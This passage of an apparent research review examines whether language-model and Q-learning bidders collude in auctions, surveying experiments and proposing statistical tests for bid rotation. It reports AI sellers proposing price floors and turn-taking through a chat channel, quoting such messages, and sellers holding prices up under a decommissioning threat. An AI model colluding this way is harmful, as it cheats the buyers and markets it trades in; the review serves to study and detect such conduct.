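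Bidders collude by waiting for the payout to rise. Suppose the job would cost each of two bidders $10, and both wait until the payout reaches $20. If the platform breaks the tie with a coin toss, each expects to earn $5. Either could accept at $19.99 and earn almost $10 for certain, but the other would see that the job went early and could accept later jobs at $10.

Tolety's model gives a formula for when such collusion can last in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where bidders would find it worthwhile to carry out every threat. The condition derived earlier for tied bids is a threshold of this kind. Under it, bidders with a discount factor of 0.8 could keep payouts high in a group of five but not in a group of six.

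In simulations with several language models and no communication, Tolety found prices above the competitive level in small auctions. Prices fell to that level as the number of bidders grew, as the theoretical model predicts.

That pattern fits the theory, but bidders who ignored their incentives could produce it too. Suppose each bidder picks a random payout between $10 and $20 and accepts when the platform's offer reaches it. The job goes to whoever picked the lowest number, so the average payout is $13.33 with two bidders, $11.67 with five and $10.91 with ten. The average falls toward the $10 cost as bidders are added, even though no bidder changes its behavior. To rule this out, we would check whether each bidder accepts earlier when it has more rivals.

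Tolety reports that some models coordinated through focal points, which are choices people expect each other to make without discussion, such as a round number. Others waited patiently in a way that tracked the incentives in the theory. The patient strategies are better evidence of strategic behavior, since random choices would not track those incentives.

Focal points, such as round numbers, could help bidders that don't communicate settle on the same payout. But two copies of the same model might also choose the same round number because they share a default, without either predicting the other's choice.

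Tolety describes the results as the first evidence, to the author's knowledge, of tacit collusion among language-model bidders. Whether they are the first depends on whether the low bids that Fish and colleagues had already found in first-price auctions count as tacit collusion. Both studies suggest that language models can bid uncompetitively without exchanging messages when there are few of them. Tolety also concludes that changing the structure of the market can do more to prevent this than limiting the models' capabilities.

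### A market with buyers who bid back

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) compared sellers who could message each other with sellers who could not. Five sellers and five buyers, all of them language models, traded an unspecified metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round.

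In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks, the prices at which they offer to sell. The program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask. They traded at the average of the two, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 led to a trade at $93. Each agent saw the current bids and asks, recent history and its own notes.

This differs from a tender in two ways that matter for collusion. The buyers can hold out for a lower price, whereas the buyer in a tender usually takes the lowest bid. All five sellers can also trade in the same round, so a seller can make a sale without taking business from a rival, which is impossible in a tender with one contract.

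Agrawal and colleagues use $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100, as the competitive price. Prices above $90 favor the sellers but don't by themselves show that the sellers colluded, because supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100: five sellers each want to sell one lot, and five buyers each want to buy one. Suppose everyone bids and asks $96. A seller who asks $95 instead still trades, but at $95.50. A seller who asks more, or a buyer who bids less, loses the trade. Nobody gains by changing only their own price, so $96 is as much an equilibrium of a single round as $90 is.

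For the same reason, collusion need not unravel from the last round, although the prompts told the agents that there were 30.

### Higher prices and fewer sales

Agrawal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to run ten sessions with messages and ten without. A third condition added a warning to the sellers' prompt, presented as coming from the company's chief executive, that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission sellers with poor margins. The table gives average prices and profits for each condition, with 95 percent intervals, and a rough estimate of the number of lots traded.

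| Sellers | Average trade price | Profit of all five sellers | Trades out of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) | about 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) | about 43 |
| Messages and pressure on margins | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 (200 to 593) | about 23 |

The estimated number of trades is total profit divided by average profit per lot. It is rough because the published prices are averages per round, and some rounds had more trades than others. The profits must be for all five sellers together, because a single seller would earn only $600 even if it sold a lot for $100 in every round.

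Messaging affected what the sellers tried to do more clearly than what they achieved. Sellers who could talk asked for more than $90 on average, and their asks moved closer together over the session. Sellers who could not talk stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. The high asks at the start partly reflect the design, because Agrawal and colleagues opened each session with random asks between $95 and $100 to keep a stray first offer from influencing the rest.

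The effect on trade prices is much less clear. The average price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the intervals overlap, and the interval for sellers with messages includes $90. So this experiment gives no sign that silent sellers raised prices above the midpoint, and only weak evidence that messages helped sellers get more per lot.

Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers who coordinated more often earned less overall. Estimates of the number of trades suggest this was because they sold fewer lots. Sellers who could send messages held out for higher prices, but the buyers did not give in, and many lots went unsold. Pressure on margins made this worse. The sellers earned about $16 instead of $8 on each lot they sold, but sold fewer than a third as many. However, the warning about margins rewarded a high average price, which sellers can protect by refusing low-priced trades. These sellers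 may have followed the warning and given up some of the profit that the rest of the prompt told them to seek.

Every group of sellers earned less than half the competitive benchmark of $1,500, which is what the sellers would have earned between them if all 150 lots had traded at $90. Those who agreed to hold prices up still engaged in explicit collusion, which doesn't have to be profitable. Agents in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* also used an optional chat channel to set price floors.

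Adding an overseer that read the sellers' messages and could restrict them brought the average price down to $86.24.

### GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A separate set of sessions compared sellers built on GPT-4.1 with sellers built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44 and the Claude sellers at $88.63, again with overlapping intervals. Claude sellers lowered their asks more readily to get a sale. Groups of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers traded at an intermediate average of $89.37 but earned the most, $638.

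GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers and also earned more, $603 against $536. This contradicts the general finding that coordination reduced profit, although the profit intervals overlap here too. The buyers may have mattered as much as the sellers. These sessions included buyers built on both models, and the GPT-4.1 sellers earned about $150 more than they did in the main sessions with messages, almost as large a difference as that between sellers with and without messages.

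In each round, GPT-4.1-mini scored a seller's coordination from 1 to 4 by reading its private reasoning, but not its messages. When Agrawal and colleagues repeated the scoring ten times on 500 samples, the scores agreed almost perfectly, so the scorer was consistent, but this doesn't show that it recognized collusion correctly. They also give a one-cent cut in an ask as an example of a tacit signal to other sellers, but a seller that wants to undercut a rival by as little as possible would make the same cut.

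### Prices can rise without cooperation

Language-model sellers got higher prices without communicating in a simulated market for household electricity. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated ten households with spare solar power and ten that needed electricity. GPT-5-mini chose the prices for all of them over 100 rounds. Households that failed to trade with each other bought from the grid at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour or sold to it at 10 cents. The market price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. The amount traded stayed high, so these sellers profited from the increase, unlike those in the metals market.

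Lotfi and colleagues compare the 18 cents with an equilibrium price of 15. As in the metals market, supply and demand were equal, so any price between 10 and 20 cents would clear the market, and 15 is only the midpoint of that range.

The pricing rule also gave each seller a reason to raise its ask even if the others did not. Everyone traded at the average of the lowest successful bid and the highest successful ask. If those were 19 and 15 cents, the price was 17. If the seller asking 15 cents had asked 17 instead, it would still have traded, and the price would have risen to 18 for everyone. That seller would have gained immediately, unlike one that keeps its price high in a tender.

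Lotfi and colleagues argue that the price rose because buyers do better at any price below the 20 cents they would pay the grid, so sellers learn that they can keep asking for more. But sellers likewise did better at any price above the 10 cents the grid paid them, so this doesn't explain why the price moved in the sellers' favor rather than the buyers'. A simple learning algorithm that mostly repeated whichever price had paid best, and occasionally tried a random one, also settled above the midpoint, at about 16.5 cents. At least some of the increase may therefore have come from the market's rules rather than anything peculiar to language models.

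*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used a double auction with a more precise benchmark. The 11 buyers had different values and the 11 sellers had different costs, set so that supply met demand at $2.00, with six trades per round. The design copied a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, whose human traders averaged $2.03 in the fifth and last round. The agents received only their own value or cost and the history of offers, and could not send messages.

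Prices differed across the three models, each of which was run ten times. With GPT-5.4-mini, the price started at $2.33 and fell to $2.13. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it averaged between $2.18 and $2.26 from the second round on. With GPT-5.4, it was below $2.00 in three of the five rounds. The GPT-5.4 agents made only two to four trades per round on average, because they kept improving their offers by a cent without closing the gap between buyers and sellers.

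The GPT-5.4 results suggest that language models may often be poor at finding the competitive price and can miss it in either direction. This could explain the Gemini prices, which on their own might look like collusion. Struski and colleagues argue that such errors make high prices and small, repeated price cuts harder to attribute to collusion. Their GPT-5.4 agents made one-cent moves as both buyers and sellers, so the same moves by Agrawal's sellers may have been a bargaining habit rather than a signal.

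### Sealed-bid tenders are largely untested

*ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates China's national drug procurement, in which firms submit sealed prices for supplying public hospitals and the several lowest bidders win. The simulation uses records for 325 drugs. Each firm is represented by an agent built on the Qwen3 language model, which bids repeatedly for the same drug, choosing prices between the firm's estimated cost and the government's ceiling.

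The agents seem to have lowered their prices as they repeated the tender. They bid below their own cost, which the instructions ruled out, in 1,470 of 112,150 responses (1.3 percent), and never bid above the ceiling. Wang and colleagues attribute the below-cost bids to agents pushing their bids ever closer to cost and occasionally going too far. We would expect competition to lower bids, but an agent can lower its bids over time and still end up above the benchmark.

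Many prices were well above cost. In one batch, low-cost firms bid an average of 36 percent of the ceiling, with a profit margin of 34 percent, while high-cost firms bid 57 percent of the ceiling, with a margin of 61 percent. It is hard to say whether those margins are too high, because Wang and colleagues wanted to reproduce real firms' bids and so compared the agents with those firms rather than with a competitive equilibrium. They also had to estimate costs, which firms keep secret. Competition was softer than in a tender with one winner, because for many drugs between half and four fifths of the bidders won, and even losing firms could sell some of the remaining volume. A firm in that position can bid well above cost without any help from its rivals.

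The model behind the agents affected profits. On seven drugs, agents built on a reasoning version of Qwen3 earned an average of 85 million yuan, compared with 53 million for GPT-5.4.

In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, one language-model merchant also submits sealed offers against three rule-based rivals. Each rival starts $3 above cost, raises its margin after a win and cuts it after a loss. GPT-5.4 earned $1,936 with high reasoning and $266 with reasoning off. With more reasoning, models missed fewer profitable sales but gave up more profit by charging too little when they won. Even the best model earned less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have made. These results don't suggest that language models quote high prices by default when they compete for customers.

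Wholesale electricity auctions are closer to procurement than the household market is, because generators compete to supply a fixed demand. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated such an auction with four generators, but the bidders were reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, rather than language models. Some of these algorithms kept prices above the competitive level in ways that looked collusive, but other high prices were not necessarily collusive.

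To test for collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou waited until the algorithms' bidding had settled into a pattern, then forced one generator to bid for immediate profit. They checked whether the others cut their prices in response and later raised them again. They also retrained the algorithms with little memory and little weight on future profit, which should make collusion harder to learn. The second test would be easy to run on language models because an experimenter could remove past results from the prompt.

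No published experiment appears to have tested several language-model sellers in a repeated sealed-bid tender with known costs and a competitive benchmark. The simplest version would reverse the Fish auction by having two sellers with the same cost compete for a contract that goes to the lower bidder. In theory, the results should mirror those of the original, but GPT-4's bids there were so sensitive to prompt wording that a model told to quote for a contract might not behave like one told to bid for an item.

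## Do language-model bidders take turns winning?

Language-model sellers have offered to take turns in an experiment that let them send messages, but the published account doesn't show how often they followed through. No published auction experiment appears to show language models settling into turns without messages. The published results of the Fish auctions leave out who won, so they can't show whether the bidders took turns.

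### How to tell rotation from luck

If two bidders make the same bid in every auction and a fair coin decides each winner, ten auctions have 1,024 equally likely lists of winners. Only two of those lists alternate perfectly, which gives the earlier figure of once in 512 tries.

Bidders who take turns may occasionally miss one, so it helps to count switches, which are auctions won by a different bidder than the previous auction. Ten auctions offer nine chances for a switch. If coin tosses decided the winners, each chance would have a probability of 1/2, and there would be 4.5 switches on average. Seven or more switches would occur about 9 percent of the time, and eight or more about 2 percent of the time.

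A loose rotation takes a longer record to detect. If the loser of each auction wins the next one 60 percent of the time, we would expect 5.4 switches in ten auctions, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 300 auctions, the length of a run in the Fish experiment, we would expect about 179 switches, compared with 149.5 if coin tosses decided the winners. The standard deviation under coin tosses is about 8.6, so the difference would be easy to detect.

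Equal shares of the wins are much weaker evidence of turn-taking. If coin tosses decided ten auctions between two bidders, each would win five about a quarter of the time, and the split would be six-four or closer about two thirds of the time. Of the 252 possible lists with five wins each, only two alternate perfectly. All four lists below have equal shares.

| Winners, auctions 1 to 10 | Wins for A and B | Switches out of 9 | Successive pairs of auctions in which each bidder won once, out of 5 |
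|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A B B B B B | 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B A A B A B B B A A | 5 and 5 | 5 | 3 |
| A B B A A B B A A B | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A B A B A B A B A B | 5 and 5 | 9 | 5 |

The second list comes from the competitive bidders in the earlier invented example, where coin tosses picked the winners. The third is a rotation that the switch count misses. Each bidder wins once in every pair of auctions, but the order reverses from one pair to the next, so the number of switches is close to what luck would produce. Counting the pairs in which both bidders win reveals the rotation, but it gives weaker evidence, because coin tosses would split all five pairs this way one time in 32. An investigator who tries many such patterns on the same list will eventually find one by chance, so investigators should choose the test before looking at the data.

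The coin-toss comparison assumes that the bidders are equally likely to win. If one is stronger and wins each auction with probability p, regardless of earlier results, the chance of a switch in winner from one auction to the next is 2p(1 − p). This chance is 32 percent for a bidder that wins 80 percent of the time, and it is never more than 50 percent for any p. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) uses this limit to study how often language models change their choices in repeated games. In auctions, if the winner switches well over half the time across a long record, one bidder being stronger cannot explain the pattern.

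### Measures for more than two bidders

With three bidders, counting how often the winner changes can mislead. If A and B alternate, the winner changes from each auction to the next even though C never wins.

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, define perfect alternation among n bidders as each bidder winning exactly once in every run of n consecutive auctions. They propose six scores for how close a record comes to this, each averaged over all such runs. For each run, AALT, one of the stricter scores, divides the number of bidders who won exactly once by the number of wins.

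When each auction has one winner, AALT for two bidders is the share of auctions in which the winner differs from the previous one. For three bidders, a run of three auctions scores 1 if each bidder won once, 1/3 if one bidder won twice, and 0 if one bidder won all three. If all three bidders were equally likely to win each auction, the average score would be 0.44. The record in which A and B alternate and C never wins scores 0.33, so it is further from a three-way rotation than random winners would be.

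Another of the six scores, EALT, gives two bidders half a point even when the same one wins twice in a row, so bidders who win at random average 0.75. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore compare each result with the score of agents acting at random.

Their simulations also show that agents can earn similar amounts without taking turns regularly. Q-learning agents competed repeatedly for a single prize. Among the agents that earned anything, the lowest earner often got more than 90 percent as much as the highest, yet the agents took turns less regularly than agents acting at random. No published study appears to have applied these scores to language-model bidders.

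### Alternation that nobody planned

Even perfect alternation doesn't show that either bidder is giving way to the other. Suppose an item is worth $1 to each of two bidders, who see the same feedback as the agents in the Fish experiment. A bids 60 cents and B bids 50, so A wins. A learns that 50 cents would have been enough to tie and bids 51 next time. B learns that the winning bid was 60 and bids 61, so B wins the second auction. By the same reasoning, B then lowers its bid to 52 and A raises its bid to 62, so A wins the third.

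These bidders alternate wins perfectly, although each is only trying to beat the other's last bid as cheaply as possible. Their bidding differs from a stable rotation because the winning bid rises by a cent in every auction, while a planned rotation could hold the price steady.

In procurement, winners may also alternate because a firm that has just won a contract is too busy to compete for the next one.

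### A market with a chat channel

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the main experiment in which language-model sellers discussed taking turns. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds.

In each round, the buyers submitted sealed bids and the sellers submitted sealed asks. The program matched buyers with sellers, and each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. The agents could see past trades but not their competitors' current offers. Their private valuations were correlated, so an agent could infer something about the others' valuations from its own value or cost.

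The prompt gave each agent one goal, to maximize its total profit over the session. It also included realistic details, such as the name of an exchange for illiquid assets and a data delay of 20 milliseconds. The agents could message any buyer or seller who accepted messages, through a channel described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp. They could also stay silent by sending an empty message. The prompt included instructions for sending messages but did not mention coordination.

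Sellers used the channel to propose minimum prices, and some also proposed taking turns winning. GPT-4o wrote to another seller: "This round: you set 71, I set 70 → I win. Next round … you win." This is a standard rotation in which the $71 ask is the cover bid. OpenAI's o4-mini told the other sellers to ask for at least $80 so that its ask of $79 would be matched with a buyer, and promised to rotate in the next round.

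xAI's Grok 4 proposed a slightly different rotation: "Let's rotate who gets the high bid… Next cycle S3, then S2." Trades were priced at the midpoint between the bid and the ask, so a seller matched with a buyer bidding $90 would earn $10 more than with one bidding $70, for the same ask. Sellers could therefore take turns trading with the highest bidder even if all of them made a sale.

OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and gave each agent's conduct an "illegality" score out of 10. The post reports the share of games in which each of 13 models scored 7 or more:

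| Model | Games scored 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19% |

The other five models fell between 26 and 57 percent.

### What the illegality scores leave open

The score behind these percentages covers anything o3 judged anticompetitive, not just rotation, and most of the quoted messages are about minimum prices. o3 also does not seem to have identified rotation reliably. In one game, it described Gemini 2.5 Pro as enforcing turn-taking among the sellers, but the quoted message set slightly different asking prices for all three and promised "three high-priced trades" in the same round. If all three sold, they were not taking turns.

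The score also covers agreements between a buyer and a seller. In some runs, sellers could not message other sellers, and buyers could not message other buyers. Claude Opus 4 scored 9 in one of these runs for repeatedly agreeing with a buyer that it would ask $40 and the buyer would bid $64, so that they traded at $52. Such a deal may undermine a sealed-bid market, but it is not a cartel, because a seller and its customer are not competitors.

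The figures for different models are hard to compare because several models could play in the same game, so a model's percentage may depend partly on its partners. For example, the listing gives the same game number for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 labeled each of them as having started the scheme in that game. The post also doesn't give the number of games each model played, so we can't tell whether the gap between 75 and 71 percent is meaningful.

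The judge was one of the 13 models, and the post reports no comparison between the judge's scores and those of human readers. The post was not peer-reviewed.

The prompt may have encouraged collusion without mentioning it. It described each agent as only an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks, which were outside the agent's remit. An agent could take this to mean that someone else would stop it if it broke the rules. The experiment did not test the prompt without that sentence or with an explicit ban on coordinating prices. The post suggests testing such a ban as a next step.

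Most importantly for rotation, the post doesn't report how often sellers carried out the turns they proposed, or whether doing so raised their profit. The effect on profit matters because the sellers that Agrawal and colleagues studied asked for higher prices when they could talk, but sold less and seem to have earned less. How often sellers took turns would be easy to work out from the game logs. As many as three sellers could sell in each round, so an analyst would have to look at who gave up a sale or the best buyer, and whether that seller got its turn later. If only one of the three could sell in each round, the analyst could look instead for a perfect rotation, which luck would produce over eight rounds in about one in 1,100 games.

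### Taking turns in coordination games

Researchers have also studied whether language models take turns in simpler games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose one of two options and earn something only if their choices match, but each prefers a different option. In a typical version, the first player earns 10 and the second earns 7 if both choose the first option, and the amounts are reversed if both choose the second. If they alternate between the two options, each averages 8.5 per round. Bidders in a rotation must similarly agree on who gets the better outcome each time.

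The 2023 version of *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, gave early evidence that taking turns was difficult for a language model. GPT-4 failed to follow a partner that alternated, even though it could predict the pattern. It began alternating from the sixth round when the prompt asked it to predict its partner's choice before making its own. The agents in the Fish auctions wrote down observations and plans before bidding, which may help in the same way, although nobody asked them to predict the rival's bid.

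Later models have done better at matching their partner's choice. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which introduced software for running such games between language models, found that Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly at the end of repeated play, GPT-4o coordinated moderately, and Llama 3.1 405B coordinated little. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 for 25 models across a broader set of games.

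Two players can coordinate perfectly without taking turns if they always choose the first player's favorite option. Over ten rounds they earn 100 and 70, a total of 170. Two players who alternate also earn a total of 170, so neither the coordination rate nor the total distinguishes rotation from always choosing one player's favorite.

Messages don't necessarily help models coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play ten rounds, with and without exchanging a message before each choice. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost always mismatching to matching moderately often. With messages, it improved only slightly and ended up matching less often than it did without them. Llama 4 improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. Each configuration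 had only ten runs and the results varied widely, but they are a reason not to assume that sellers who propose taking turns will manage to do it.

### Two agents alternating in step

The Battle of the Sexes rewards players for choosing the same option, but bidders in a rotation must bid differently so that one wins and the other loses. Lorè and colleagues studied a closer match, a game called Snowdrift. Each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each earns 3. If both choose B, neither earns anything. If they choose differently, the player who chose B earns 5 and the other earns 1. Two players who take turns choosing B therefore average 3 each, the same as if both always chose A.

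Pairs of small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten rounds. Without messages, both agents changed their choice every round in 583 of 600 pairs built on Qwen 2.5 and in 526 of 599 pairs built on Granite 3.3. In 88 percent of those Qwen pairs and 80 percent of those Granite pairs, the agents made the same choice each round instead of taking turns: both chose A, then both chose B, then both chose A again. They earned an average of 1.5 per round, half of what taking turns would have given them.

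The remaining pairs did take turns, but may have started by accident. Suppose each Qwen agent, independently of its partner, opens with its less common choice 6 percent of the time and then switches every round. About 12 percent of pairs would start on different choices and stay out of step for all ten rounds, which matches the proportion that Lorè and colleagues found. For Granite, the less common opening would need to occur about 11 percent of the time. Each such pair would easily pass the test against coin tosses even though neither agent was responding to the other.

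Allowing messages did not make these agents better at taking turns. Across the four games and four models that Lorè and colleagues tested, agents changed their choice in 64 percent of rounds without messages and 19 percent with them. With messages, the agents more often settled on both choosing A, and their earnings rose. The nearest equivalent in an auction would be for both bidders to tie at a low price, which makes rotation unnecessary when the item has the same known value to both.

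*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar weakness in a larger set of games, with about 53,000 plays. Two copies of the same model tended to do well when both should make the same choice, because they reasoned alike. This similarity hurt them when they needed to choose differently, since neither had a reason to be the one that gave way. Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't solve the problem.

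Two copies of a model may find it easier to start taking turns in an auction than in Snowdrift. If they tie in an auction, the auctioneer picks the winner at random, and from then on the copies have different histories. They could then follow the rule that the last winner gives way, which Banchio and Skrzypacz considered a plausible start for silent bidders. In Snowdrift, two copies that make the same choice also earn the same amount, so the result doesn't distinguish them. The failures in these games are therefore limited evidence about what the same models would do in an auction.

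### Proposed turns and silent turns

A seller that writes "next round you win" is attempting explicit collusion. The chat-channel experiment is evidence that several models from mid-2025 would make such an offer unprompted, at least when told that someone else was responsible for risk checks. Showing that they took turns winning would also require evidence that sellers gave up sales when it wasn't their turn, and that the other sellers did the same in return.

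Silent rotation is harder for bidders because they would have to find the pattern from past results alone and accept losing an auction they could have won, without any promise about the next. No published study appears to show language models doing this in an auction. Studies of coordination games don't provide that evidence either. Those that measured how often players' choices matched can't distinguish taking turns from one player repeatedly getting the better outcome. The clearest silent alternation, among the small models in Snowdrift, was mostly two agents changing moves in step rather than taking turns.

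A simple first test would be to rerun the Fish auction and record the winners. If the winner changed in well over half of the auctions, the experimenters could force one bidder to win out of turn. A bidder that was enforcing a rotation should then start bidding competitively or claim an extra turn, while one that was only alternating by habit would keep bidding as before.

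## Which auction rules change the result when simpler learning algorithms bid?

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an auction that Banchio and Skrzypacz had used to study Q-learning. Q-learning bidders need little computing power, so a researcher can simulate a million auctions, change one rule and run the simulation again. Economists have varied the payment rule, the feedback, the reserve price and the number of bidders in such simulations. No published study appears to have varied the first three with language models that bid repeatedly for an item of known value. The simulations are therefore the best available guide to which rules might matter, although their results conflict for some rules.

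### How a Q-learning bidder learns

Each of Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders keeps 19 numbers, one for every permitted bid from 0.05 to 0.95. The number Q(b) estimates the total discounted profit from bidding b now and making the best-looking bid from then on. After each auction, the bidder updates only the number for the bid it made:

new Q(b) = (1 − a) × Q(b) + a × (profit + d × highest Q).

The learning rate, a, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Banchio and Skrzypacz used a = 0.05 and a discount factor of d = 0.99.

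Suppose two bidders each bid 0.30 for an item worth 1, and each has a Q(0.30) of 35, the highest of its 19 numbers. A win earns 0.70 and raises Q(0.30) to 35.0175, while a loss lowers it to 34.9825. Each bidder wins half the time, so Q(0.30) stays near 35, the value of an average profit of 0.35 per auction when d is 0.99.

A bidder usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but occasionally it bids at random, with a probability that starts at 2.5 percent and shrinks towards zero. All the estimates also start too high, which pushes the bidder to try every bid early on. The bidder keeps no record of who won or what its rival bid, so it cannot follow a rule such as "bid competitively if the other bidder cheats".

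### First-price and second-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of up to a million auctions each. In second-price auctions, both bidders settled on 0.95, the competitive bid. In first-price auctions, revenue averaged only 0.24, about 75 percent less, with a wide spread between runs. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the average bid at about 0.3.)

The theory of repeated auctions would not have predicted this, because a discount factor of 0.99 is high enough to sustain both low ties and rotation in either format. In the second-price auction, where these bidders competed, the minimum discount factor with 19 permitted bids is 0.514 for ties and 0.027 for rotation.

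Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what happens after one bidder experiments. In a first-price auction, the sequence goes roughly like this:

1. Both bidders bid 0.30 and earn 0.35 per auction on average.
2. One tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. Its estimate for 0.35 overtakes its estimate for 0.30, so it switches.
3. The other now loses every auction at 0.30. Its estimate for that bid sinks until it starts trying others, and it stops losing when it matches 0.35.
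4. Both now earn 0.325 on average, slightly less than before. Their estimates for 0.35 fall, and bids of 0.30 start to look better again.
5. With some luck, both try the lower bid at about the same time, find that it pays more, and stay there for a while.

The bidders keep moving among several low bids instead of climbing to 0.95. In step 2, a bidder profits most by outbidding its rival by a single increment, so the two bids meet again only slightly above where they started.

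In a second-price auction, a bidder that outbids a rival's 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.80. So it has no reason to keep its bid close to 0.30, and the rival may have to bid 0.80 to stop losing. Each round of experimentation by the bidders therefore tends to push both bids higher.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations for why bidders compete in second-price auctions but bid low in first-price ones, and found evidence against each. The first was that second-price auctions are easier to learn because one bid is best whatever the rival does. Bidders still competed when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, which leaves no such bid, as long as most of the weight was on the lower bid. The second was that first-price bidders stay low because they have fewer profitable bids to find, since a random jump from 0.35 to 0.80 costs them money. The pattern remained when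 bidders could experiment only with neighboring bids, which removed that difference. The third was that second-price bidders never discover low bids. When they were started at 0.40, they climbed back to the competitive level, while first-price bidders stayed low.

The best support for Banchio and Skrzypacz's explanation is that second-price bidders also ended up below the competitive level when they added an artificial pull towards low bids. They concede that the movements of two algorithms with 19 bids each are hard to describe exactly, so the five steps are an interpretation of the simulations, not a proof.

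Low bids also persisted when the algorithms never stopped experimenting. In a run of 100 million auctions with a constant 0.1 percent chance of a random bid, first-price bidders bid low most of the time.

### Revealing the bid that would have won

If the auctioneer reveals the rival's bid after each auction, a bidder can work out what each of the 19 possible bids would have earned and update every estimate at once. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's 500 first-price simulations of this kind, bids rose to about 0.90, where the coarse bid steps remove the incentive to go higher.

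The extra information stops the bidders from returning to lower bids. While the rival bids 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would earn nothing, so the bidder's estimate for 0.30 falls after every auction. Without this information, a bidder that moved up to 0.35 would keep its old, favorable estimate for 0.30 and later return to that bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same feedback that benefits the auctioneer could instead help bidders collude if their algorithms remembered recent bids and responded to them, for example by taking turns winning.

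In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Tai (2026) gave Q-learning sellers that kind of memory. Two sellers, each with a cost of zero, bid between 0 and 1 in steps of one sixth. The lower bid won, and tied sellers split the contract. Each seller kept a separate set of estimates for each of the 49 pairs of bids in the previous auction, so it could learn to react to a price cut. The discount factor was 0.95.

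After 100,000 auctions, bids averaged about 0.6 across 100 repetitions, and the 5th percentile was 0.5. Tai compares this with a competitive bid of 1/6. But the allowed bids are so far apart that both sellers bidding 1/3 is also an equilibrium of the single auction, because each earns 1/6 from the tie and would earn the same by undercutting to 1/6. The average bid of 0.6 is still almost twice 1/3. It is also above the 0.5 that random bidding would average, so the sellers did learn to charge more.

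In one run, a seller had learned to respond to a cut from 2/3 to 1/2 by bidding 1/6 in the next auction. Tai treats this as only suggestive of punishment. About 20,000 random bids were spread over 49 × 7 = 343 estimates, or about 58 each, so some learned responses may be left over from early in the run.

Tai's result fits Banchio and Skrzypacz's warning, since these sellers saw each other's bids and still kept prices high. The result doesn't show that the memory caused the high prices, because there was no comparison group of sellers without it.

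### Reserve prices

With a reserve price of 0.2, Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price bidders settled on higher bids. The outcomes looked roughly like those without a reserve, but with everything below 0.2 cut off. The second-price bidders continued to compete.

A reserve price may also help bidders coordinate on the lowest bid that can win. In a separate simulation, Banchio and Skrzypacz let bidders choose negative bids, which amounted to staying out. The bidders never settled on those bids, but they coordinated more often on 0.05, the lowest bid that could win. While both bidders are still bidding roughly at random, a bid of 0.05 wins almost 30 percent of the time if the rival can bid less, and almost never otherwise. The added wins give the bidder a chance to learn that the bid is profitable. Bids below a reserve price have the same effect, so the auctioneer should not expect much more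 than the reserve.

### More bidders

Adding a third Q-learning bidder made low bids in the first-price auction harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99, but they returned at 0.999. In theory, three bidders can keep tied bids low with a discount factor of only about 0.667. The algorithms needed a much higher one, probably because they were not using the threats that the theory assumes.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also added a bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1. The two learning bidders then mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have earned them the most together. Adding the random bidder therefore raised their bids and made their coordination less profitable.

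In Tai's procurement auctions, adding a third seller lowered the average bid from about 0.6 to about 1/3. With three sellers, a bid of 1/3 is no longer competitive, because a seller can raise its profit from 1/9 to 1/6 by undercutting the others. The buyer therefore still overpaid, but by much less than with two sellers.

### Which design choices matter most

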